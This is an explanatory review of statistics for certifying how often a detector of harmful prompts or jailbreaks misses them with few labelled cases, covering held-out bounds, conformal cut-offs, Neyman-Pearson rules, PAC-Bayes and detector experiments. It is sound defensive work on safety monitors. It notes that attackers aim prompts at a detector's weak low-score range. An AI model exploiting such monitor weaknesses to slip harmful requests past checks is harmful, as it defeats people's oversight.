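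The textbook alternative is to add two standard errors to the observed error rate, assuming that the rate follows a bell curve. This fails for good detectors. Shah and Shanian give the example of a classifier that made no errors on 107 test cases. The bell-curve interval ran from zero to zero, while the exact upper bound was just over 3% (at δ = 2.5%). Their other comparisons are less useful because they apparently used the spread of a single error instead of the spread of the average, which made the bell-curve intervals far too wide, such as −41% to 51% for an observed error of 5%.

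### Only the harmful cases count

The harmless cases don't appear in the formula, so a team with 1,000 labelled prompts, 20 of them harmful, can certify a miss rate of 14% at best, while a team with only 60 prompts, all harmful, can certify 4.9%. Labelling more random traffic helps only by finding more harmful cases. At the rate Mishra and colleagues found, 3.66% of responses, a team would have to label about 1,600 to find 59 harmful ones. If 1% of the traffic were harmful, it would have to label about 5,900.

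Red-teaming produces harmful prompts faster, but the bound then applies only to requests like those the red-teamers write. The prompts must also be independent draws, and variants of one trick are not. Suppose a team's 60 prompts come from six attack families, ten from each, and the six families are a random sample of those that attackers use. Picking one prompt at random from each family gives six independent draws. If the detector catches all six, the bound is 39%, compared with 4.9% for 60 independent prompts. The other 54 prompts carry some information, but using it requires an assumption about how alike the prompts in a family are.

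### Setting the cut-off from ranks

Most detectors produce a score and classify a prompt as harmful if its score is above a chosen cut-off. A conformal threshold is a cut-off chosen from the ranks of the labelled cases by running a permutation test on each new prompt.

The hypothesis under test is that the new prompt is harmful. If it is, and if it is exchangeable with the n labelled harmful prompts, then its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. A low rank is evidence against the hypothesis. The p-value is

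p = (1 + number of labelled harmful prompts that score no higher than the new one) / (n + 1).

The detector passes the prompt as harmless only if p is at most α, the average miss rate the team will accept. A harmful prompt gets through only if the test rejects a true hypothesis, which happens with probability at most α. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives a more general form of this p-value, for any score and any set of labels.

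The test amounts to a fixed cut-off, so it doesn't have to be run separately for each prompt. If k is α(n + 1) rounded down, the detector passes exactly those prompts whose scores are below the k-th lowest among the n labelled harmful prompts. With 60 harmful prompts and α = 5%, 0.05 × 61 = 3.05, so the cut-off is the third-lowest score. If no scores tie, the average miss rate is 3/61, or 4.9%.

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). If α is lower than that, k is zero, the test can never reject "harmful", and the detector blocks everything. The highest average catch rate that n harmful cases can support, unless the detector blocks everything, is therefore n/(n + 1), which is 93.8% for 15 cases, 98.4% for 60 and 99.0% for 100. These limits depend only on the number of cases, so a better detector doesn't change them, though it gives fewer false alarms at the same cut-off.

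*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster, Stanton and colleagues, 2024) explains what exchangeability contributes to this argument. The test has to weight each possible ordering of the cases by its probability, and exchangeability makes all the weights equal, so counting ranks is enough. In principle, the same test works for any data if someone knows the probability of every ordering. Nobody knows these probabilities for future harmful requests, and the computation would in general be far too large.

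Tibshirani and colleagues treat conformal prediction as a test of whether all n + 1 cases, with the proposed label filled in, are exchangeable, whereas it is usually presented as a test of the new case's label. A rejection can therefore mean either that the prompt is harmless or that it is a harmful prompt of a kind the labelled set does not represent. The detector passes the prompt in both cases.

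### Ranking within the harmful class

The bound applies to the miss rate because the ranks come from harmful cases only. A team could instead pool all 100 labelled prompts and rank each by how badly the detector's score fits its true label. That would give a valid guarantee, but only about overall error, which can be low even when the miss rate is much higher. Vovk makes the same objection using a predictor that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, where an overall error rate of 5% is inaccurate for both groups.

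He fixes this by computing each p-value within a category, comparing a prompt assumed to be harmful only with harmful cases and one assumed to be harmless only with harmless cases. The proof is unchanged because it needs exchangeability only within the category. The team can also set a different α for each kind of error.

Running both tests on a new prompt can rule out one label, both or neither. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, studies how often each outcome occurs once the cut-offs are fixed. Two detectors with the same guaranteed miss rate can differ greatly in how many prompts they leave undecided, which changes the workload for a team that sends those prompts to human reviewers.

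The same is true of false alarms if the team uses only the harmful-class cut-off. One harmful prompt with an unusually low score can lower the cut-off so far that the detector blocks much of the harmless traffic. The team can measure the false-alarm rate on its harmless cases, because they weren't used to set the cut-off. If the detector marks 4 of 80 harmless prompts as harmful, the held-out bound on the false-alarm rate is 11%. With δ = 5% for each bound, both bounds hold for at least 90% of the labelled sets the team might have drawn.

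A team could use finer categories than the two labels by giving each attack family its own cut-off. Each cut-off would then be set using only that family's cases, and five cases can't guarantee an average catch rate above 83%. No useful guarantee can hold for every individual prompt. Vovk proved a version of this in 2012, and Tibshirani and colleagues derive it from the theory of hypothesis tests.

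The argument concerns a prompt that has no realistic chance of appearing in the labelled set. The labelled data look the same whether that prompt's label is clear or a coin toss. A method whose answer includes the correct label 95% of the time, even for the coin toss, has to return at least 1.9 of the two labels on average. It can't tell the two cases apart, so it returns as many labels in the clear case and would answer "harmful or harmless" for nearly every prompt.

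### How far an average guarantee can mislead

With 19 harmful cases and α = 5%, the cut-off is the lowest of the 19 scores, and the average miss rate is exactly 5% if no scores tie. But if the cases are independent draws, the arithmetic used earlier for 20 prompts shows that the true miss rate exceeds 14.6%, nearly three times α, for one labelled set in twenty.

Angelopoulos and colleagues give the general distribution of the miss rate. Each of the n harmful prompts' scores can be replaced with the share of all harmful requests that score lower. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the detector. The miss rate for a cut-off at the k-th lowest score is the k-th smallest of the n shares, so it exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. The mean is k/(n + 1), which is the average guarantee, and the spread around the mean shrinks only as n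 grows.

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that once the labelled cases are fixed, the true rate is a single unknown draw from this distribution. The rate that the team observes also varies randomly with the test set.

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, encountered the problem in aircraft design, where a large dataset may contain few examples from any one region of the aircraft. They simulated a method designed to be right 90% of the time, using 1,000 labelled cases and then 100, and the results closely followed the Beta distribution. Under the classic guarantee, the method's average success rate with 100 cases is between 90% and 91%, but the standard deviation from one labelled set to the next is about three percentage points, compared with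 just under one for 1,000 cases.

### The next ten harmful requests

A team may care more about the next few attacks than about the long-run miss rate. Suppose it has set its cut-off at the lowest score among 19 labelled harmful prompts, and ten more harmful prompts arrive. The detector catches all ten exactly when the lowest of the 29 scores belongs to a labelled prompt. The chance of that is 19/29, or 66%, so at least one harmful prompt gets through about a third of the time.

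If each of the ten requests independently had a 5% chance of getting through, the chance of no misses would be lower, at 60%, and the chance of three or more would also be lower, at 1.2% instead of the true 3.3%. Misses cluster because all ten requests face the same cut-off, and a cut-off that is too high lets many of them through.

*Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain, 2024) describes the clustering exactly with a Pólya urn. For the team with 19 cases, the urn starts with one ball marked "miss" and 19 marked "catch". Each new harmful request corresponds to drawing a ball and returning it with another of the same kind. The first request gets through with probability 1/20. If it does, the second gets through with probability 2/21, because the first miss is evidence that the cut-off is too high. The chance of ten catches in a row is 19/20 × 20/21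 × … × 28/29, which simplifies to 19/29.

The urn also gives a high-confidence bound on the number of misses in the batch. Three or more misses have a probability of 3.3%, so the team can state with δ = 5% that the detector will miss at most two of the ten. To state that it will miss none, the team needs n/(n + 10) to be at least 95%, which takes 190 labelled harmful cases. A simpler method, which Gazin and colleagues trace to Vovk, divides the 5% equally among the ten requests and needs 199.

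These batch figures assume only exchangeability, whereas the Beta distribution requires independent draws. But the 5% is the chance of a false statement when both the labelled set and the batch are drawn at random, so a team with an unlucky labelled set of 19 will make false statements about more than 5% of the batches it goes on to test.

### A cut-off with a high-confidence guarantee

To get a guarantee about its own labelled set, the team can set the cut-off at a lower-ranked score. With 100 harmful cases and a target miss rate of 5%, the average guarantee allows a cut-off at the fifth-lowest score, but the true miss rate is then above 5% for 44% of the sets the team might draw. With a cut-off at the second-lowest score, it is above 5% for only 3.7% of them, so the target holds with δ = 5%. The lower cut-off causes more false alarms.

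This is the same as the held-out bound. A cut-off at the second-lowest score leaves one of the 100 labelled harmful prompts below it, so the detector has one miss, for which the table gives a bound of 4.7%. Vovk noted the resemblance between the two guarantees. Because of it, a team that fixes the rank in advance can use the same harmful cases to set the cut-off and bound the miss rate, and the bound is no weaker than if someone else had supplied the cut-off.

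The exact binomial formula is worth using here because it gives a tighter bound than Vovk's simpler version, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the average guarantee. For 100 cases, that adds 12 percentage points. With a cut-off at the fifth-lowest score, the simpler version therefore gives a bound of 17%, compared with 8.9% from the exact formula.

Statisticians reached the same rule through work on Neyman-Pearson classification, which aims to keep the more serious error below a fixed level and then make the other as small as possible. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half from each class. For each dataset, they took the obvious approach of choosing the cut-off that brought the observed rate of the serious error down to 5%. The true rate was below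 5% in only about half of the datasets, and cross-validation did no better.

Their algorithm uses the rank rule instead, and it needs a minimum number of cases, because even the strictest rank fails if (1 − α)ⁿ is above δ. The minimum is ln δ / ln(1 − α), rounded up:

- 59 cases for a miss rate of 5% with δ = 5%
- 45 cases for a miss rate of 5% with δ = 10%
- 29 cases for a miss rate of 10% with δ = 5%

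(The paper's discussion reverses the last two.) The cases used to set the cut-off must be separate from those used to train the classifier. By default, the algorithm trains on half of the serious class and sets the cut-off with the other half, so the minimum rises from 59 cases to 118. A team with 20 harmful prompts would have only ten left to set the cut-off, giving a bound of 26% on the miss rate. This is a strong reason to start from a detector already trained on other data.

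One of their real examples has about as many rare cases as a good red-team set. Of the 6,365 records used to predict state-led mass killings, only 60 preceded one. With the best of the three classifiers they tried, they suggest a 20% ceiling on the share of killings missed, at δ = 10%, for users who can accept a false-alarm rate of up to 40%.

When the rare class is too small for the rank rule, a stronger assumption about the data can make up for the lack of cases. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, discuss a dataset of 181 lung cancer patients, of whom 31 had the rarer type. Even if all 31 were used to set the cut-off, the lowest error rate the rank rule could guarantee at δ = 5% would be 9.2%. They propose a method with no minimum sample size, which assumes that the measurements in each class follow a bell curve and that both curves have the same shape.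 This method sets the cut-off from the fitted curve instead of the lowest few scores.

Relying on a fitted curve looks like a poor tradeoff for a detector of harmful requests. The miss rate depends on the low end of the harmful scores, where 20 cases give almost no evidence about whether the curve fits. Attackers also try to write prompts that score in this range.

### Choosing among detectors, layers and cut-offs

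All these bounds fail if the same harmful cases also decide which detector the team uses. Suppose a team tries ten detectors on its 20 harmful prompts and keeps one that catches them all. If each detector really misses 14% of harmful requests and they err independently, any given detector has a 4.9% chance of catching all 20, but the chance that at least one does is 39%. In that case, the team would report an upper bound of 13.9% on the miss rate, which is below the true rate of 14%.

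The same applies to settings within one detector. A detector that reads a language model's internal states can take them from any layer, and trying 32 layers on the same cases amounts to trying 32 detectors.

One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. The failure probabilities of the candidates' bounds then add up to at most δ, so the chance that any bound fails is at most δ, and the team can pick any candidate. The table shows how much this loosens the bound when the chosen detector has no misses and δ is 5%.

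| Candidates tried | Bound with 20 harmful cases | Bound with 100 harmful cases | Cases needed for a bound of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.9% | 3.0% | 59 |
| 10 | 23.3% | 5.2% | 104 |
| 32 | 27.6% | 6.3% | 126 |
| 100 | 31.6% | 7.3% | 149 |

The correction grows slowly with the number of detectors tested on the same cases, but the team has to count every detector it tested on them, including those it dropped early. If the detectors tend to miss the same prompts, the correction is stricter than necessary.

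The other remedy is to choose the detector using some of the harmful cases and compute the bound from the rest. With 20 cases split in half, the bound is 26% however many candidates the team tried. When there are no misses, halving the cases has the same effect on the formula as squaring δ, while the correction divides δ by the number of candidates. At δ = 5%, the two methods therefore give the same bound at 20 candidates, whatever the size of the set. With fewer candidates, the correction gives a tighter bound. Splitting is better for open-ended tuning, where nobody can say how many versions the team tried.

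Zwart recommends the same kind of split for other rates a team may want to report, such as how often the detector gives a definite but wrong answer. The team sets the cut-offs on one group of labelled cases and measures the rates on another. His exact guarantees cover only rates named in advance, for a rule that is already fixed. If a team compares many cut-offs and picks the one with the best figures, it can use those figures for planning but not as guarantees.

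A team can make some choices after seeing the data without weakening the bound on the miss rate. If it fixed a rank in advance, it can still lower its cut-off, because a lower cut-off never misses more harmful cases. The bound may not hold if the team raises the cut-off. The team can also choose among detectors by their scores on harmless prompts alone, since the harmful cases then play no part in the choice. It cannot choose by AUROC and keep the same bound, because AUROC also depends on the scores of the harmful cases.

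Gazin and colleagues give batch bounds that hold for every cut-off at once, so a team can choose its cut-off freely. The simplest bound adds a fixed margin to the average guarantee. With 100 labelled harmful cases, a batch of 100 harmful requests and δ = 5%, the margin is about 21 percentage points, so an average guarantee of a 5% miss rate becomes a bound of 26%. They also describe tighter bounds that can be computed by simulation.

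Their results also allow the detector to adapt to the team's own prompts, provided it uses only the text and not the labels, and treats labelled and new prompts alike. Their demonstration used 5,000 training examples from one source but only 75 labelled and 75 new cases from another. Adapting the predictor to the unlabelled inputs made its predictions much more precise with the same average guarantee. After adaptation, the scores are exchangeable but no longer independent, so the average and batch guarantees still hold, but the held-out bound does not.

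## Trials on ordinary datasets with 40 to 200 labelled cases

A team that trains its own detector can set some labelled cases aside for a held-out bound, or it can train on all of them and use the worst likely assignment bound. Bax and Callejas tested the second method in 2008, and Bax tested an improved score in 2015. They worked with flowers, medical records and artificial data, never with prompts, and their classifier was always one-nearest-neighbour. There were four problems:

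- **Iris:** tell two species of flower apart from four measurements, with 40 labelled and 4 working cases drawn from 100 flowers, 50 of each species.
- **Linear:** tell which half of a cube a random point lies in, with 100 labelled and 10 working cases.
- **Nonlinear:** the same cube cut into eight smaller ones, each with the opposite label from the three it shares a face with, again with 100 labelled and 10 working cases.
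- **Diabetes:** classify medical records of Pima Indians, 500 in one class and 268 in the other, with 200 labelled cases and 15 working cases (12 in the later trials).

Bax ran 1,000 trials for each problem and each δ. Each trial drew the cases at random, computed the bound and compared it with the classifier's actual error on the working cases. The table gives the averages at δ = 10% for two scores. The error score is the number of mistakes a retrained classifier makes, and the near-neighbour score is Bax's weighted count of disagreeing neighbours, with a weight of 0.5.

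| Problem | Actual error | Gap between bound and error, error score | Gap, near-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0% | 21.3 points | 1.7 points |
| Linear | 6.7% | 19.4 points | 11.4 points |
| Nonlinear | 18.6% | 24.5 points | 24.2 points |
| Diabetes | 32.2% | 22.5 points | 25.2 points |

The near-neighbour score helped a lot where the classes were well separated and hardly at all on the nonlinear problem. It made the diabetes bound worse because a patient's closest neighbours often have the other label. If Bax had fixed a smaller weight in advance, even the diabetes bound would have improved.

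The diabetes bounds were too high to be very useful. In the 2008 trials the average error was 32% and the average bound, at δ = 10%, was 52%. Putting every patient in the larger class would give an error of only 35%, so the bound could not show that the classifier had learned anything. Much of the gap between the error and the bound comes from the small batch size. Even if the long-run error were known to be exactly 32%, a bound that held nine times in ten would have to allow for seven errors in a batch of 15, or 47%.

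All these figures are for overall error, not the miss rate.

### Explaining the iris results by counting

The iris classifier made no errors in any trial, so the gap equals the bound, and counting predicts it well. Suppose a labelling mislabels one of the four working flowers, and this causes an error only at that flower. The flower is on the working side in 4/44 of the splits, or 9.1%. If δ is above 9.1%, the test rejects all four labellings of this kind. It also rejects labellings with two wrong labels, whose share is only 0.6%, so the bound is zero.

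At δ = 5%, random tie-breaking rejects each one-error labelling with probability 5/9.1, or 55%. With a separate draw for each, the test rejects all four labellings only 9% of the time. Otherwise the bound is one error in four, so it averages 22.7% even though the classifier is perfect. The next table compares these calculated figures with Bax's results.

| δ | Average bound predicted by counting | Near-neighbour score | Error score |
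|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 24.9% | 24.9% | 40.8% |
| 5% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 29.6% |
| 7.5% | 13.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.7% | 21.3% |
| 12.5% | 0% | 0.0% | 18.2% |

The near-neighbour score is close to the prediction at every δ, so a better score could gain little on these data. The large improvement at δ = 10%, from 21.3% to 1.7%, is partly due to the choice of δ, which is just above 9.1%. At δ = 5%, the improvement is only about six percentage points. If ties count against the actual split, no score can certify zero errors at δ = 5% with fewer than 76 labelled flowers.

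The error score does worse because one wrong label can cause errors at neighbouring cases, as it does with leave-one-out errors. If the mislabelled flower is the closest neighbour of one other flower, an error also occurs in every split that has the mislabelled flower on the labelled side and the other flower on the working side. This raises the share of splits with an error from 9.1% to 17.5%, so the test is no longer guaranteed to reject the labelling at δ = 10%.

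### Larger batches

Bax and Callejas also kept 40 labelled flowers and varied the number of working cases from three to ten. At δ = 10%, the bound from the error score rose from 20% to 33%, and the bound from the leave-one-out score rose from 23% to 52%. The bound from the stricter count, which requires both of a case's closest neighbours to disagree with it, rose from 7% to 45%. The bounds were lower at a larger δ but still rose with the number of working cases. At δ = 30%, the bound from the error score rose from 0.2% to 13%.

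They attribute the growth to having fewer labelled cases for each working case. That can't be the whole explanation, because the percentage mostly falls as the batch grows if the detector is fixed in advance. If such a detector were right on all 40 labelled flowers, the counting rule would allow one error in a batch of five, or 20%, and also one in a batch of ten, or 10%. The difference probably comes from retraining. When a labelling has several wrong labels, most other splits put some of them on the labelled side, where they cause more errors, so the actual split no longer stands out.

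These trials used batches of at most 15 cases, so they are a poor guide to how the method would perform on a queue of 300 prompts.

### How often the bounds were wrong

The iris trials can't test the guarantee, because the error is always zero and so no bound can be too low. The nonlinear problem is a better check. Bax and Callejas recorded both the bound and the error in 1,000 trials at each of three values of δ, using the error score with 1,000 sampled splits.

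| δ | Bound too low | Bound exactly right | 10 or 20 points too high | 30 points or more too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% | 50.5% |
| 20% | 6.4% | 13.3% | 53.1% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 11.0% | 19.6% | 54.2% | 15.2% |

The bound was false about a third as often as δ allows. A bound is false only if the test rejects the correct labelling and every other labelling with at least as many errors, which is much less likely than rejecting the correct one alone. This makes the bounds conservative, and half of those at δ = 10% were at least 30 points too high.

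The average gap can hide failures of the bound when δ is large. On the linear problem at δ = 30%, the near-neighbour score had an average gap of 1.0 point, with a standard deviation of 10.6. The gaps could not vary that much around so small an average if none were negative, so the bound must have been too low in some trials, and those trials lowered the average.

### Comparison with VC and held-out bounds

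Bax and Callejas compared their results only with bounds based on VC dimension, which measures how flexible a class of classifiers is. For a class of dimension d and a classifier with no errors on its t training cases, the bound is

error ≤ (2/t) × (d × log₂(2et/d) + log₂(2/δ)).

At δ = 30%, this gives 1.5 for iris, 0.65 for diabetes and 0.62 for the two artificial problems. The permutation bounds averaged about 0.01 for iris, 0.42 for diabetes, and 0.14 and 0.27 for the artificial problems.

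The VC figures are easy to beat. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the iris figure is uninformative. The figures are for linear classifiers because the VC bound doesn't apply to nearest-neighbour ones. They also assume no training errors, although no linear classifier could come close to fitting the nonlinear problem. Finally, they cover every future case and every linear classifier at once, while the permutation bound covers one classifier on at most 15 cases.

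A held-out test on the same working cases is a fairer comparison. Suppose someone trains on 20 of the 40 labelled flowers and tests on the other 20. If the classifier gets all 20 right, a single error among the four working cases has a share of 4/24, or 16.7%. Because this is above δ = 10%, the best possible bound is one error in four, or 22% on average with the random tie-breaking used in the trials. That is about the same as the error score's 21.3% and far worse than the near-neighbour score's 1.7%.

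However, the even split is not the best for such an easy problem. A classifier trained on four flowers and tested on the other 36 would get a bound of zero at δ = 10% if it classified all 36 correctly, which is plausible when the species are so well separated. A classifier built elsewhere could be tested on all 40, and if it made no errors, its bound would be zero at δ = 10% and one in four at δ = 5%. This matches the best the permutation bound can do, and it requires no retraining.

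On the linear problem, the even split leaves 50 cases for testing. At δ = 10%, its bound on the ten working cases would be 20% if the classifier got two, three or four of the 50 wrong, and 30% if it got five wrong. The permutation bound averaged 18% with the near-neighbour score and 26% with the error score, so it has at best a small advantage here.

The permutation bound therefore helps most when a team has no usable existing detector, can't set aside labelled cases for testing, and has only a few new prompts to check. It also needs a distance measure that places harmful prompts close to other harmful prompts. A team that can start from an existing detector should use a held-out bound instead.

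### PAC-Bayes bounds

Holding cases out has a cost that the bound doesn't reveal, because a classifier trained on fewer cases is usually less accurate. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid the split and, unlike the permutation bound, cover all future cases from the same source. Before seeing the data, the team fixes a probability distribution over classifiers, called the prior. It then uses all the data to choose a second distribution, the posterior, and draws a classifier from it at random for each verdict. The bound depends on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. If the randomly drawn classifiers make no errors on the N labelled cases, a standard version of the bound is

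error ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / N).

In *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) studied how tight PAC-Bayes bounds could be with about 30 to 60 cases. To favour the method, they used artificial problems with a single input variable, and they used 80,000 similar problems to learn the prior and training method that made each bound tightest.

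The exact held-out bound was still the tightest, with 40% of the cases used for training and 60% for testing. PAC-Bayes was slightly tighter than the Chernoff bound, a looser but simpler held-out formula. Foong and colleagues also proved that, on average, no bound obtained through the usual PAC-Bayes proof can be tighter than the formula above with the 2√N removed. They cite a 2005 comparison by John Langford in which held-out bounds also did better on datasets of about 145 cases.

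At the same 40% split, the held-out classifier had the lowest certified error, but its true error was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes classifier, which had learned from all the cases. A team that chose a detector by lowest certified error alone could therefore deploy the worse one.

In *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, Gorriz (2026) shows how the divergence affects results on real data. Gorriz used brain scans from 376 people, half of them with Alzheimer's disease, and set aside the scans of 94. A neural network reduced each scan to eight numbers without using any diagnoses. Gorriz then trained a simple classifier on each number separately, using the other 282 people. The classifiers had error rates between 28% and 35% on those same 282 people.

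At δ = 5%, the VC bounds on these classifiers were between 0.958 and 1. The PAC-Bayes bounds were between 0.435 and 0.499, just low enough to certify that the classifiers beat a coin toss. The smallest sample size tried that gave a bound below 0.5 was 200 people for five of the eight numbers and all 282 for the other three. A classifier that used all eight numbers together had an error of 28%, the same as the best single number, but its bound was 0.53. Its divergence was 28.9, compared with about 6.4 for a single number.

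These divergences would give loose bounds with only 100 labelled prompts. If the classifier makes no errors on the prompts and δ = 5%, the formula gives a bound of 12% for a divergence of 6.4 and 29% for 28.9. Holding out 50 prompts would give a bound of 5.8% if the classifier labelled them all correctly.

Gorriz used the 94 held-out people only to check the results, but their data can also give a held-out bound. The eight-number classifier was wrong on 27 of them (28.7%), so the exact formula bounds its error at about 37% at δ = 5%. This is much lower than the PAC-Bayes bound of 53%, which used three times as many people.

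The study also reports bounds between 0.35 and 0.42 for the single-number classifiers, using formulas that add a margin to the error on the training cases. Gorriz warns that these formulas are not automatically valid when the classifier was trained on the same cases. The simplest of them, Hoeffding's, adds the same margin as Vovk's simpler bound. A nearest-neighbour classifier makes no errors on its own training cases, so with 200 diabetes records and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's formula would put its error below 9%, but the actual error in Bax's trials was 32%.

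### Intervals from resampling

Laber and Murphy (2012), in *Small Sample Inference for Generalization Error in Classification Using the CUD Bound*, took a different approach for medical studies too small to spare a test set. Their method estimates the largest gap between training error and true error among the chosen classifier and others that fit the training data almost as well. Because the true errors are unknown, it uses the bootstrap, drawing many new samples with replacement from the labelled cases and treating the original cases as the whole population. The 95th percentile of the largest gap from each sample becomes the margin on either side of the training error.

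Laber and Murphy tried their method on eight real and four simulated datasets with 30 training cases, repeating each trial 1,000 times. The intervals were meant to contain the true error 95% of the time, and did so 96.1% to 100% of the time. They were also very wide, averaging 43 to 62 percentage points depending on the dataset. There is no proof that the method reaches the stated confidence, and Laber and Murphy list one as future work. The results on these twelve datasets are evidence that it works, but the permutation bound has stronger support.

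One of the rival methods they tested takes an error estimate from resampling and puts it into the exact held-out formula, as if it came from a separate test set. With 30 cases, the resulting interval contained the true error less than 95% of the time on five of the twelve datasets, and only 41% of the time on a set of mammogram data. A team with 100 prompts should also avoid putting its cross-validated error into this formula.

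### Testing a detector or testing a training procedure

Cross-validated figures often support a broader claim, such as "fine-tuning on 99 prompts gives a detector that is wrong less than 10% of the time". That claim is about the average result of a training procedure, whereas the guarantees above apply to a detector, or a distribution of detectors, that a team already has. Luo and Barber (2024) prove in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that the broader claim is nearly impossible to certify from a small dataset.

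Their result covers any test that runs the procedure on data of its choosing and looks at the output, including every form of cross-validation. The test must be valid for all procedures and all data sources, so it may wrongly certify a bad procedure with probability at most δ. Suppose there are N labelled cases and the claim is that training on n cases gives an average error below τ. If the true average error is R and the correct label is always clear from the input, the chance that the test certifies the procedure is at most about

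δ × (1 + (τ − R)/(1 − τ))^(N/n).

The exact version replaces τ with a slightly larger number. In their example, N is n + 1, the two labels are equally common and the question is only whether the procedure beats a coin toss. Even a perfect procedure then passes with probability at most about 2δ, or 10% when δ is 5%.

The target of 10% error is harder still. With 100 labelled prompts, 99 of them used for training, and δ = 5%, a perfect procedure would pass at most about 6% of the time under the exact version, hardly more often than a procedure that should fail. Training on 19 prompts instead allows several independent runs, but raises the maximum pass rate to only about 10%.

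Luo and Barber also show that it doesn't help to assume the procedure is stable, meaning that leaving out one training case changes its errors very little. The number of labelled cases still has to be many times the size of the training set, unless the procedure is so stable that almost every training set leads to the same error rate.

Testing one finished detector is still easy, because its errors on held-out cases are direct evidence about it. The limit doesn't apply to the permutation bound either, because the bound concerns the detector trained on the actual labelled cases and its errors on a particular batch. A team that retrains every month on new prompts can't apply either guarantee to the next version, even if it trains in exactly the same way, and has to compute a new bound each time.

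## Experiments with safety detectors and few labelled examples

Bax and Callejas tested classifiers that started from raw measurements, such as four lengths taken from a flower. A detector of harmful requests can start from a language model that already represents much of what a prompt means, so it may have far less to learn from the labelled cases. Experiments since 2023 suggest that 100 labelled prompts, and sometimes fewer than 20, are enough to train a detector that scores well. But researchers usually needed many more labelled cases to test these detectors than to train them.

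### Training on 15 to 80 examples

Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, used prompt-tuning, which leaves the language model unchanged and puts a few artificial words, ten in most of their tests, in front of every input. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent those words, about 82,000 of them for PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters.

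With 80 training examples, this detector spotted offensive sentences better than BERT, an older and much smaller model that other researchers had trained on 24,000 examples. The sentences were hard to spot because crowdworkers had written them to be offensive and still get past an existing classifier. T5 XXL, a model with 11 billion parameters, needed 500 examples to beat BERT.

In the tests on dialogue and online comments, Mozes and colleagues trained for 20 passes through the 80 examples and used up to 500 more labelled cases to choose the pass that produced the best detector. A team with 100 labelled prompts that trains on 80 has only 20 left to make that choice, and using them leaves none for an error bound. Half of the training examples came from the class the detector was meant to identify, but that class made up less than 10% of one collection of comments, so finding 40 such comments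 by labelling at random would take more than 400 labels.

In 2024 the number of training examples fell further. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns the prompt into a new list of numbers called a hidden state. In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier on the hidden state from a single layer. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a small open model, it had 897 parameters.

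They compared it with GPT-4o, then one of the most capable general-purpose models, at telling harmful content from harmless content and at detecting prompt injections, which are attempts to make a model depart from its developer's instructions. The scores are weighted F1, which combines how many cases of each class a classifier finds with how often its predictions of that class are right. A perfect score is 1.

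| Task | Source of the hidden states | GPT-4o's score | Examples needed to match or pass it | Score with that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.82 | 15 | 0.87 |
| Harmful content | Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.82 | 55 | 0.83 |
| Prompt injection | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.92 | 55 | 0.92 |
| Prompt injection | DeBERTa v3 | 0.92 | 75 | 0.93 |

The comparison somewhat favours the small classifiers, because they learned each dataset's class boundary from training examples, while Sawtell and colleagues did not train GPT-4o on those datasets. Still, the result is striking for such a small classifier trained on 15 examples.

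The researchers knew how well the detector did only because they scored it on 1,700 further labelled cases. On a balanced test set, a score of 0.87 means about 13% of the verdicts are wrong, and with 1,700 cases the held-out bound on the error rate is about 14%. With the same error rate on 100 test cases, the bound would be 20%.

Sawtell and colleagues also used the 1,700 cases to find the best layer by computing a test score for each one, and the scores differed widely. On prompt injections, a classifier on Qwen's final layer needed 1,000 examples to outperform GPT-4o, while one on a middle layer needed 55. A team with only 100 prompts has to choose the layer using those prompts or rely on someone else's finding that middle layers work best.

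The harmful-content test has a more serious weakness, because its classifier could have scored well by learning to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat. The harmful prompts came from SALAD, a benchmark of unsafe questions, and the harmless ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Such shortcuts can be very easy to find. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on word frequencies to tell which public collection an email came from, and it was right 97.7% of the time.

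A held-out bound would not reveal the problem, because the held-out cases come from the same two collections. The bound would hold for SALAD questions and LMSYS messages, but it would not apply to a harmful request typed by an ordinary chatbot user. The prompt-injection test is more convincing because all its cases came from one dataset.

### A detector based on distances

To use nearest neighbours, as Bax did, a team needs embeddings that place harmful prompts close together. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, November 2026) showed how much this depends on training the embedding model.

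1. Train an embedding model further, so that it places prompts of the same class closer together and prompts of different classes farther apart.
2. Sort the harmful examples into clusters and take the centre of each as a prototype. Do the same for the harmless examples.
3. Compare a new prompt's distance from the nearest harmful prototype with its distance from the nearest harmless one.

The method used between 1,488 and 15,846 labelled examples, depending on the dataset, and isn't meant for very small datasets. On new cases from the same source, it correctly classified 94% and 95% of cases in two prompt collections and 80% in a collection of questions with answers. Without the extra training of the embedding model, it would have correctly classified only about 79% of cases in the two prompt collections.

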